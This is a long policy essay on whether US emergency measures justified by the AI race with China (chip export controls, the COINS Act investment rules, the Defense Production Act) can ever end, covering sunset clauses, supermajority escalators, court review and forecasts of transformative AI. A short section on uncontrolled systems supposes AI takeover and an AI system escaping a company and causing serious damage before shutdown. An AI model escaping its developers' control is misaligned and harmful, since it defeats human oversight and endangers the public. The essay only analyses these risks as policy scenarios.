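American policy would have to change before parity could be an endpoint, because a government that aims at dominance has failed if its rival catches up. When Biden declared the emergency over rivals' technology, he named China's advancement as the threat, and parity would prove that China had advanced. The chip controls are meant partly to prevent parity, so China could reach it only if the controls failed or didn't matter much, and officials might respond by tightening them.

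A wide gap doesn't help the case for repeal either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia, so the export controls should stay. Dan Wang, who thinks American labs lead by only six to nine months, wants the United States to pull further ahead. Each position is reasonable alone, but if both are accepted, no gap, wide or narrow, would end a measure.

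Presidents have given up on superiority before. Richard Nixon campaigned in 1968 on restoring a clear military lead over the Soviet Union. A week after taking office, he told reporters that he preferred the word "sufficiency" to either "superiority" or "parity". The Soviet Union was about to have as many land-based missiles as the United States, and he thought Congress would not pay for a lead large enough to matter.

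## Could the arrival of transformative AI end the emergency?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. Its arrival could give the race a winner, but in most outcomes the government would still have a reason, or at least a motive, to keep its AI-race measures. People would also struggle to agree that it had arrived. OpenAI and Microsoft once made part of their business depend on such an event but have since replaced much of that arrangement with calendar dates.

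### How a small lead could become permanent

The argument that the AI race has a finish line depends on AI being able to improve AI. Companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If the models take over most of that work, a company slightly ahead could use its better model to improve faster than its rivals, widening its lead until nobody could catch up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage, in his sense, would let its holder achieve complete world domination. How fast an AI system improves, he reasoned, depends on the effort that goes into improving it and on how hard it is to improve:

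speed of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

At first, people supply most of the effort to improve an AI system. Beyond a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Progress then speeds up unless further improvements become harder just as fast.

The leader's prospects then depend on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the size of the leader's head start. The United States launched its first satellite about four months after Sputnik. If the AI transition takes decades, a rival four months behind will go through it alongside the leader. If it takes a week, the leader will finish before the rival starts. Bostrom thought that a transition lasting months or years could produce either outcome.

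When progress speeds up, a fixed lead in months also becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. At the pace of 2025, the leader is ahead by half a year's progress. If both go ten times as fast, the leader is ahead by what would have been five years' progress, roughly the difference between GPT-3, a 2020 model that wrote passable paragraphs, and the reasoning models of 2025. An army might do a lot with such an advantage in six months. But if progress then slows, the rival will have much the same systems half a year later.

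### The hope of an "eternal 1991"

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described how democracies might use such a lead. He wanted a coalition of democracies to get ahead in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries might find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amodei wrote that, optimistically, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

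He said that the lead might be only temporary and described making it last as a hope. He runs a company that would benefit if governments adopted the plan, though that doesn't make his reasoning wrong.

The plan does contain an endpoint, since the coalition would have little reason to keep chips from China if China accepted the offer. But if China refused, the restrictions would help preserve the coalition's advantage, and they might have to be permanent if that advantage is meant to be eternal. What happened after 1991 isn't very encouraging either, since American export controls outlived the Soviet Union.

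### Do the returns compound?

Arbel and Tokson agree that self-improving AI is the strongest argument for expecting a durable lead, but they doubt that the gains would compound. With language models, each further performance gain of the same size has so far required multiplying the computing power. They expect chips, factories and electricity to ultimately limit progress, and Chinese companies may be better placed than American ones to overcome some of these limits. They argue that competitors will soon catch up once their own systems begin improving themselves, unless self-improvement has exponential returns.

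A calculation illustrates the two sides' disagreement. Suppose an AI system's ability doubles in the first twelve months, and every doubling makes research twice as fast. The table shows how many months each doubling takes, depending on how much more work it needs than the previous one.

| Doubling | 1.5 times the work | Twice the work | 3 times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
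| Second | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Third | 6.8 | 12 | 27 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 12 | 40.5 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 12 | 60.8 |

If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, any number of doublings would fit into four years, so the process would continue until a shortage of chips or power stopped it. If each takes three times as much, progress slows even though AI still speeds up research. Bostrom's argument needs something like the first case to hold, at least for a while.

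The best recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff wouldn't be surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused it.

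This counts against Arbel and Tokson, who wrote six months earlier. If returns were falling steeply, AI's help would probably not have sped up progress so much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement".)

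But Anthropic's pace may have doubled because of a one-off gain from adopting AI tools, in which case progress would continue at the new speed rather than keep accelerating. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. When it included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, though it thought the way companies measure their models might explain the difference.

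The estimate also doesn't show that a rival couldn't speed up in the same way a few months later. It makes a finite race more plausible than it was in May 2026, but it provides much less evidence about whether the winner would keep its advantage.

### If the leader's advantage lasts

If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage over China and kept it, officials could no longer say that China might gain one first. Lifting the restrictions would also carry little risk, because better chips would not make China dangerous if it could never catch up.

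A government that won the race would still have reasons to keep its emergency measures. It might not be sure that its advantage was permanent, and its officials would be inclined to credit the measures for the win. Opponents of the measures might also have less influence than they do now. Governments depend on the cooperation of soldiers, civil servants and taxpayers, and a government whose AI systems did most of their work would depend on them less.

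The nearest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Bostrom thought the country may have had, or been able to get, a decisive advantage in those years, but it didn't use the bomb to take over the world. It quickly ended some wartime measures, including gasoline rationing, which ended on August 15, 1945. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that made most information about nuclear weapons secret and stopped the government from sharing it even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

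This suggests a winner might drop the measures that sped it up and keep those that slow its rivals. The energy secretary could stop ordering old coal plants to stay open once the race was won. The chip controls would be more likely to stay in place, because they protect the lead.

The winner might also be a company. If one American developer held an advantage over everyone else, including the American government, officials would probably ask for new emergency powers to control it. The emergency would then continue with the company, rather than China, as its justification.

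### If the rival catches up

If China reached the same level a few months later, arriving first would have brought no permanent advantage, and a measure meant to stop China from getting there first would have lost its purpose. Officials could still say, perhaps correctly, that the measure had gained valuable time. But they couldn't justify extending it by the need to win the race, because both countries would have finished.

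Governments would probably find other reasons to continue the emergency. The United States lost its lead in nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and it took that loss as a reason to seek a new lead. In January 1950, President Truman announced that the country would work on a hydrogen bomb.

Yet the Soviet success also helped to loosen the secrecy law, because secrecy is harder to defend once the rival knows the secret. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use and acknowledged that the American monopoly had ended several years earlier. The next year, Congress changed the law to let private companies own reactors and let the government share more information with allies. Amodei compared "Atoms for Peace" to his own proposal for sharing the benefits of AI, but he imagined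 democracies making the offer while they were ahead.

In AI, this outcome is most likely to end controls on things China can already make. It is less likely to end investment controls, since officials could still argue that American money would help China take the next step.

### If nobody controls the systems

The race could also end with AI systems that neither country controls. Arbel and Tokson call building superintelligence before anyone can make it reliably safe "collective suicide with extra steps". In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, said that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

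If AI systems took over, it would no longer matter which country had built them, so the original reason for the measures would be gone. But no president could then meaningfully give up emergency powers, and repealing the COINS Act would not be a priority.

A smaller accident is more relevant here, such as an AI system escaping from a company, doing serious damage and being shut down after a few weeks. Any race measure that had encouraged companies to hurry would then look like a mistake. But a government could keep the chip controls to prevent another accident, and it might ask for powers over American labs as well. The justification would have changed from the race to the reason Sanders gives.

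Such an accident might also help end the rivalry. Bennett found that hostile states settled more readily when they faced a common threat, and an uncontrolled AI system would threaten both countries. The accident could therefore remove the main reason for measures against China but create a reason for stricter measures at home.

### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to write the arrival of AGI into a contract. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use only the technology that came before AGI. A nonprofit then fully controlled OpenAI and was supposed to make sure that AGI benefited everyone, so OpenAI didn't want to give an investor its most powerful systems.

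OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its board would decide when the company had built it. The definition leaves a lot to judgment, including whether physical work counts and how much better than a person a system has to be. The board also had an interest in the answer, because declaring AGI would cut Microsoft off from later technology.

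The companies later agreed on a financial test, in 2023, according to a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news outlet. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it developed systems capable of earning its early investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion. This test is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, though people could still dispute whether a system is "capable of" earning that much. The test also has little to do with intelligence, since a company could earn that much from a very popular but unremarkable product.

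On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called a company's claim to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed watching for 10 percent economic growth instead. This test would be usable because governments already publish growth figures, but it would come late, perhaps years after AI had changed the military balance.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI's board would no longer make the final decision. The companies also made less of their agreement depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing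 revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft still has its license through 2032. So two companies with expert staff and lawyers, and a great deal of money at stake, found it easier to rely on dates than on technological milestones.

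OpenAI stood to gain if AGI arrived and had the right to declare it, so it had a reason to raise the question. An emergency law would lack this advantage. A president who declared the AI race over would give up his own powers, and the investors and chip makers who would gain from the declaration have no right to make it.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AGI would make a poor trigger under any definition. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of AI ability brings sudden effects on the world. Companies and governments have to redesign their work around a new technology before it changes the economy much, and that redesign may take decades. Businesses and policymakers would therefore learn little about what to do next from a declaration that AGI had arrived.

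They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was an unmistakable event that soon affected world politics. AGI might be recognizable only in hindsight, as industrialization was. The phrase "industrial revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s, about a century after the process began in Britain. If transformative AI resembles the industrial revolution, against which it is measured, people may not agree on when it arrived until long after they needed a date for ending the emergency.

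Their argument is strongest for hospitals, schools and offices, which change slowly. It is weaker for AI research and computer hacking, because a lab can use a new model on the day training ends. A country could conceivably gain a military advantage while most of its economy looked much the same. The threshold would then be real, but ordinary people would see little sign of it.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard this can be even for people with good information. Its safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the models it had in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after that review,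 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Anthropic had written the policy itself and had all the data, but it still took months to decide and then relied partly on a forecast. A government deciding whether to give up emergency powers would know less and have more reason to delay.

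The race also gives companies a reason to withhold the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative from the public assessment, saying it could speed up other developers. This is a sensible precaution for a company with competitors, but it leaves voters who want to know whether the race is nearly over to rely on METR's judgment.

Better tests may not solve this. METR's researchers found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A test that every leading model passes can no longer distinguish between them, so the tests become less useful as the decision gets closer.

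### Forecasts more than a decade apart

Forecasters disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. On November 27, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave much later dates in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

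| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20 percent chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median estimate of 2040 |

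These forecasts don't all predict the same event. If a law ended the investment controls when transformative AI arrived, legislators would have to choose which event counted as its arrival, and their choice could move the end date by more than ten years. The COINS Act is due to expire in December 2032, about five years after the first forecast and seven or more years before the last.

Forecasts also change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August that their forecasts had hardly moved. In November they shortened their timelines sharply, mostly because of METR's estimate. They were right to respond to new evidence, but legislators can't plan a repeal around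 a date that moves this much in a year.

The superhuman AI researcher would be an awkward trigger for ending the emergency, even if everyone accepted the forecast. Lifland and colleagues define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers with no AI. Companies can use both and never have to make that choice, so officials would have to guess which option a company would choose.

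### The order on the "era of super intelligence"

By one reading, the American government has already announced the arrival of transformative AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that mainly directs federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It neither ended nor added a race measure. Existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts and grants stay as they were, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Biden's 2023 order, the emergency behind it and the chip controls therefore all continued.

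*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake and put two replacements to a vote on his social network. He didn't claim that AI had passed any particular level of ability, so the order is poor evidence of how a government would behave after a real breakthrough. It does show that a president can declare a new era without reconsidering existing measures.

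The Treasury used the new name in its October investment proposal, and the Commerce Department used it in its November rule on data centers. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is "in a race" for super intelligence and intends to win.

The new name could make it harder to write a law that refers to the arrival of transformative AI. For now, the order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. An ordinary spam filter meets that definition. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. Until Congress adopts one, a law that ended emergency measures "when super intelligence arrives" could mean that they should have ended years ago, or that they stay in force until something undefined happens.

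## Can deadlines and votes replace a missing endpoint?

Deadlines and votes can partly replace a missing endpoint. Legislatures have let emergency powers expire while the threat behind them continued, so a measure justified by an AI race can end without anyone deciding that the race is over. But Congress usually extends a law about to expire, often in a bill about something else. When it has let a power lapse, the cause has sometimes been a dispute unrelated to whether the country still needed the power.

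### Who has to act

Most laws stay in force until their opponents put together a majority. A law with a sunset clause ends if nobody does anything, so its supporters need a majority to keep it. Ending the emergency over rivals' technology against a president's wishes takes 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 representatives. Stopping a renewal of the COINS Act in 2032 may take only 41 senators, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate.

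A legislature can require more votes for each renewal than for the one before, so that only a measure with very broad support lasts. It can also make a measure expire when a published figure passes a certain level. Judges can sometimes decide that the facts that justified a measure no longer hold, even if no politician wants to raise the question.

Some members of Congress want national emergencies to expire unless Congress votes to continue them. The best-known proposal of the period, Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, introduced in 2019, would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and would have required Congress to approve every yearly renewal. But the bill exempted emergencies that rest only on IEEPA, the law behind most sanctions, so it would not have applied to the emergency over rivals' technology.

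### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. The act lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, and offer loans, grants and purchase commitments to businesses that expand production. President Biden used it for AI in an October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

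The act has had a sunset clause from the beginning, and at first the clause worked well, helping to end much of the law before the war was over. At the 1953 renewal, Congress kept three of the act's seven titles and let four expire. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, those four had allowed the government to requisition property, cap wages and prices, settle labor disputes, and restrict consumer and real estate loans. Congress did this on June 30, four weeks before the armistice, though President Eisenhower had already lifted wage and price controls that winter.

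The Defense Production Act's expired powers had affected nearly everyone who earned a wage or bought on credit. The surviving powers mostly concerned companies that sold to the government, and Congress has kept renewing them. By February 2026 it had done so at least 53 times, or about once every 17 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Some parts of the act never expire, including the section that authorizes a committee to review foreign purchases of American companies.

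The act has lapsed at least twice in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The earlier lapse covered the whole Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush used other laws to give military orders priority, so the government kept much of the power the act had given it. The 2025 lapse coincided with a government shutdown.

Frequent renewals didn't keep the act close to its original purpose. Congress widened the definition of "national defense" to cover preparing for disasters in 1994, infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. It made the last two changes while renewing the act, so the deadline gave it an occasion to expand the law. Presidents have since used the act for baby formula and vaccines. In 2026 the Energy Department offered up to $425 million in funding under the act for upgrades to 13 coal plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline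 to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

Congress's recent extensions have been short:

| How Congress extended the act | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Defense bill, August 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Stopgap funding law, November 2025, after the lapse | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense bill, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
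| Stopgap funding law, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The September 2026 extension is one sentence that replaces a date. In the Congressional Record (2026), it appears between extensions for foreign food aid and toxic chemical fees, in a bill that began as a trade measure for African countries. Smith (2026), in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, reports that the Senate passed the whole package 90–6 and the House 370–48, and that it became law on September 2. Anyone who voted no was also voting against funding the government, so the result is poor evidence of what Congress thinks of the act.

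The deadline did prompt serious work in a House committee, which voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the act until September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would let a president put government orders first only to deal with a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Now, the president mainly has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

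That restriction might give a president another reason to prolong an emergency, since he could give orders priority only while one was declared. He already has dozens of declared emergencies he could extend.

Short extensions also lead the people who rely on a law to ask for a much longer extension. The same stopgap law extended legal protection for companies that share information about cyberattacks until December 11. Banks and utilities want Congress to continue that protection through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

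### Two surveillance powers that lapsed

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI obtain "any tangible things" for a terrorism or spying investigation with a secret court order. Congress set the section to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it repeatedly. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using section 215 to collect the phone records of nearly all Americans. The power lapsed in June 2015, and a day later Congress restored it but ended the phone records program. The deadline mattered this time because supporters of section 215 had to agree to a reform to keep any of it.

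Section 215 expired again on March 15, 2020. The House and the Senate each passed a renewal that spring, but the versions differed. President Trump, angry about how the FBI had investigated his 2016 campaign, threatened a veto, and House leaders called off the final vote. Congress has never restored the power. The FBI fell back on a narrower law from before 2001 that covers records such as hotel bills and car rentals. It could also keep using section 215 in investigations that had begun before the deadline, some of which last for years.

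The other power is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (NPR, *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). Congress's last long renewal, in April 2024, was for only two years. Congress later extended the power into June 2026, but a further renewal failed in the House (DiMolfetta, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, 2026). Section 702 then expired for the first time.

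Many members of Congress have long wanted the government to get a warrant before searching this material for Americans' messages. But the immediate cause of the lapse was Democrats' opposition to Bill Pulte, whom Trump had picked to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Trump then said he wouldn't support a renewal unless Congress also passed an elections bill, the Save America Act (Viviani, *Trump won’t back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too*, 2026).

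A month after section 702 lapsed, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found legislators in no hurry to renew it. One likely reason is that surveillance can continue for up to a year under existing court approvals. Congress still hadn't renewed it by mid-November. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives. Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports section 702, wants a vote before then because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

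Both powers ended while terrorists and foreign spies were still a threat. This is good news for anyone worried about AI-race measures, since a deadline evidently works without an endpoint. But a deadline also gives bargaining power to everyone who can block a renewal, whatever they want. Section 702, which the government considers vital, lapsed over a nomination, and Trump then tied its renewal to an elections bill.

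### Do expiry dates lead to a real review?

Supporters of sunset clauses hope that legislators will reconsider a measure when they are calmer and know more. Emily Berman studied such American laws in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) and was mostly disappointed, because Congress kept extending the Patriot Act's temporary powers without much reassessment. She was writing just before Snowden's disclosures, which were followed by the 2015 reform. That reform suggests that a deadline can work when the public learns something new shortly before it, but setting an expiry date can't guarantee that this will happen.

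Canada is a better example. After the September 11 attacks, its Parliament allowed the police to arrest people to prevent a terrorist attack and let judges compel witnesses to answer questions in terrorism investigations. Both powers would expire in early 2007 unless both houses voted to extend them. The police had never used preventive arrest, and prosecutors had tried to use the questioning power only once. The government had no majority in the House of Commons, which refused an extension by 159 votes to 124. Six years later, a government with a majority brought both powers back with a new expiry date.

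Texas has the most thorough system. Since 1977 most of its state agencies have had an expiry date, usually twelve years away, and a commission with its own staff studies each agency before the legislature votes. Legislators have abolished about forty agencies outright, merged others, and kept most, often with changes. But the commission examines ordinary bodies such as licensing boards, and its staff can see nearly everything they do. Reviewers of an AI-race measure would depend on the government for secret information about China.

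A sunset clause also makes a harsh law easier to pass. Some members of Congress accepted the Patriot Act because its most disputed powers were temporary. If legislators then renew such powers automatically, they may end up with a law they would have rejected if it had been permanent from the start.

### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a tougher kind of deadline in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a major terrorist attack, a president could use emergency powers without Congress's approval for a week, or two weeks if Congress wasn't in session. A simple majority in Congress could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent. He called this a "supramajoritarian escalator".

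Ackerman expected legislators to vote for almost anything just after an attack. The original Patriot Act vote supports his expectation, with the bill passing 98–1 in the Senate and 357–66 (84 percent) in the House. His method relies on repeated votes as the panic fades. The House approved the Act's main renewal in December 2005 by 251–174 (59 percent), which would have failed even the 60 percent stage of the escalator.

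Suppose the escalator had applied to the emergency over rivals' technology, which Biden declared on August 9, 2023, while Congress was in recess. The first vote would have come by August 23, and the threshold would have reached 80 percent by the following February. Keeping the emergency in force until early December 2026 would have required twenty votes in each chamber, seventeen of them at the 80 percent threshold. Instead, presidents have extended it with three signed notices, and Congress hasn't had to vote.

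No chamber has held a vote of this kind on the emergency, but votes on related measures give some idea of how one would go. The percentages below are shares of the members who voted.

| Vote | What it covered | Support | Highest threshold met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, July 2023 (91–6) | Making companies report some investments in Chinese technology | 94% | 80% |
| Senate, February 2025 (52–47) | Keeping the energy emergency | 53% | Simple majority |
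| House, December 2025 (312–112) | Defense bill that included the COINS Act | 74% | 70% |
| Senate, December 2025 (77–20) | The same bill | 79% | 70% |
| House, January 2026 (369–22) | Letting officials control remote access to restricted chips | 94% | 80% |

The two votes in December 2025 were on the whole defense bill, which members had many reasons to support or oppose. If one senator had switched from no to yes, the Senate would have reached 80 percent, but nobody can tell whether the investment controls gained or lost the bill any votes. The votes of July 2023 and January 2026 are better evidence because each was on a single measure. But the Senate's 2023 proposal, which never became law, required only reports, so a ban might have had less support.

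Ackerman's escalator would probably have ended the energy emergency, which only one party supported, within months. The China measures might have survived every vote, because suspicion of China is broad in both parties and has lasted for years. Ackerman designed the escalator for a shock that wears off. As long as 80 percent of Congress agrees that the race is still on, Congress can keep renewing the emergency indefinitely.

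Appeals to the race don't always produce such majorities. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws, although its supporters had argued that the country needed it to compete with China. Many senators objected to the limit over child safety and states' rights, concerns they don't have about investment controls.

The escalator has practical problems too. With forty emergencies in force, each chamber would have to hold 240 votes a year, and its leaders would soon combine them into large packages, as they did with the Defense Production Act. A fifth of either chamber could also refuse to renew a measure the country needed until it got something unrelated, and the lapse of section 702 shows how tempting that would be.

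South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency there lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority and can last up to three months, and every later extension needs 60 percent. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the government avoided these votes by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law that let a minister extend it month by month. It lasted just over two years. An American president who needed increasingly large majorities to extend an emergency could similarly look for a law without that requirement, and the chip controls already rest on such a law.

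### An emergency that depends on a number

New York has made an emergency depend on a published figure. A 1974 state law lets New York City limit rent increases for about a million apartments during a housing emergency, which the city can declare only if no more than 5 percent of its rental homes are vacant. The Census Bureau surveys the vacancy rate for the city about every three years. If the rate rises above 5 percent, the emergency has to end.

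The vacancy rate has never been that high since the law passed. It was 1.4 percent in 2023, and the emergency has now lasted more than fifty years. Tenants can reasonably reply that apartments have been scarce for all that time. But landlords argue that rent limits discourage construction and encourage tenants to stay put, which keeps the vacancy rate down. If the landlords are right, the rent limits help keep the emergency from ending.

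An indicator for AI could have the same flaw. If a law ended chip controls once China's computing power reached half of America's, effective controls would keep China below that threshold and so remain in force. An indicator that the emergency measure doesn't affect would be better, but it may have little to do with the race.

### Can a judge decide that the emergency is over?

In 1919, when wartime workers still crowded Washington, Congress passed a law creating a commission to limit rents there for two years. Congress extended the law twice, declaring in 1922 that the emergency continued. In August 1922, the commission cut rents at the Chastleton, a large apartment building, and the owners sued.

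In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a law which depends on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases". Congress's declaration of an emergency deserved respect, but a court did not have to ignore "an obvious mistake". Holmes noted that many of the wartime workers had left and builders had put up new homes. On those facts, he would have held the law no longer valid in 1924. But the case was about rents in 1922, so the Court sent it back for a judge to determine the conditions at that time.

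The Supreme Court repeated the principle in a 1934 case about mortgages and has never formally abandoned it. But it worked in *Chastleton* because judges could determine whether Washington had enough apartments. Judges are less willing to make such findings about foreign threats, and in *Ludecke* the Court left it to politicians to decide when a war had ended. Even a judge who was willing would have trouble using *Chastleton* against the emergency over rivals' technology, because Chinese technology is still advancing.

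In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered emergency powers adopted against a threat with no clear end. After the September 11 attacks, Britain allowed its government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it couldn't deport them. To do this, it had to suspend part of the European Convention on Human Rights, which a country may do only in a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Eleven detainees argued that an emergency has to be temporary.

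The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It said that its earlier rulings had never required an emergency to be temporary, and that the conflict in Northern Ireland showed one could continue "for many years". It accepted the British government's judgment that an emergency existed. But it ruled for most of the detainees, because Britain had locked up foreigners but not British citizens who posed a similar danger. The judges added that the length of an emergency could affect whether a response to it was proportionate.

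This approach suits an AI race better than *Chastleton*, under which a judge asks whether the emergency has ended and can do little about the restrictions if the race never ends. If the judge instead asks whether a restriction is fair and necessary, the court can strike it down while the race continues. But detention is a much heavier burden than a ban on buying shares, and American courts are usually lenient with economic rules.

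Winning such a case doesn't always end the power either. Britain's highest court had reached a similar result in December 2004, and Parliament let the detention law lapse the following March. But Parliament replaced detention with "control orders", which could impose curfews and electronic tags, and applied them to British citizens too, to avoid discriminating against foreigners.

### If the threat lasts, why shouldn't the measure?

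Deadlines and votes face the objection that a lasting threat calls for a lasting response. If China's use of American technology remains dangerous for thirty years, it would be foolish to drop a useful control in year seven just because a deadline has passed. Few people want the laws against spying to expire every few years. Congress passed the main one, the Espionage Act, in 1917, two months after the United States entered the First World War, and it is still in force.

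A lasting threat is a good argument against automatic repeal, but it doesn't justify automatic renewal. The government still needs some response, but a particular restriction may no longer work or do more good than harm. If Chinese companies learn to make a chip as good as the one American companies are banned from selling them, the ban does little except reduce American sales, even though the rivalry continues. A deadline can make officials explain what the restriction still achieves, which they can do without knowing when the race will end.

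Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, would trust the executive to make this judgment. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that every government must trade some liberty for security, and that in an emergency the executive makes that trade better than judges or legislators because it is faster and has more secret information. They also doubt that emergency powers only grow. American governments restricted speech in both world wars and relaxed the restrictions later, and civil liberties are broader now than they were a century ago. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that public opinion restrains presidents far more than statutes do.

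Their argument about speed weakens with time, and it hardly applies to the investment controls now that Congress has passed the COINS Act. Their argument about secrecy is better, since intelligence agencies do know things about Chinese laboratories that legislators can't discuss in public. But the relaxations they cite mostly came after wars that had visibly ended. Public opinion is also a weak restraint on rules that most voters have never heard of, and few could explain the investment controls.

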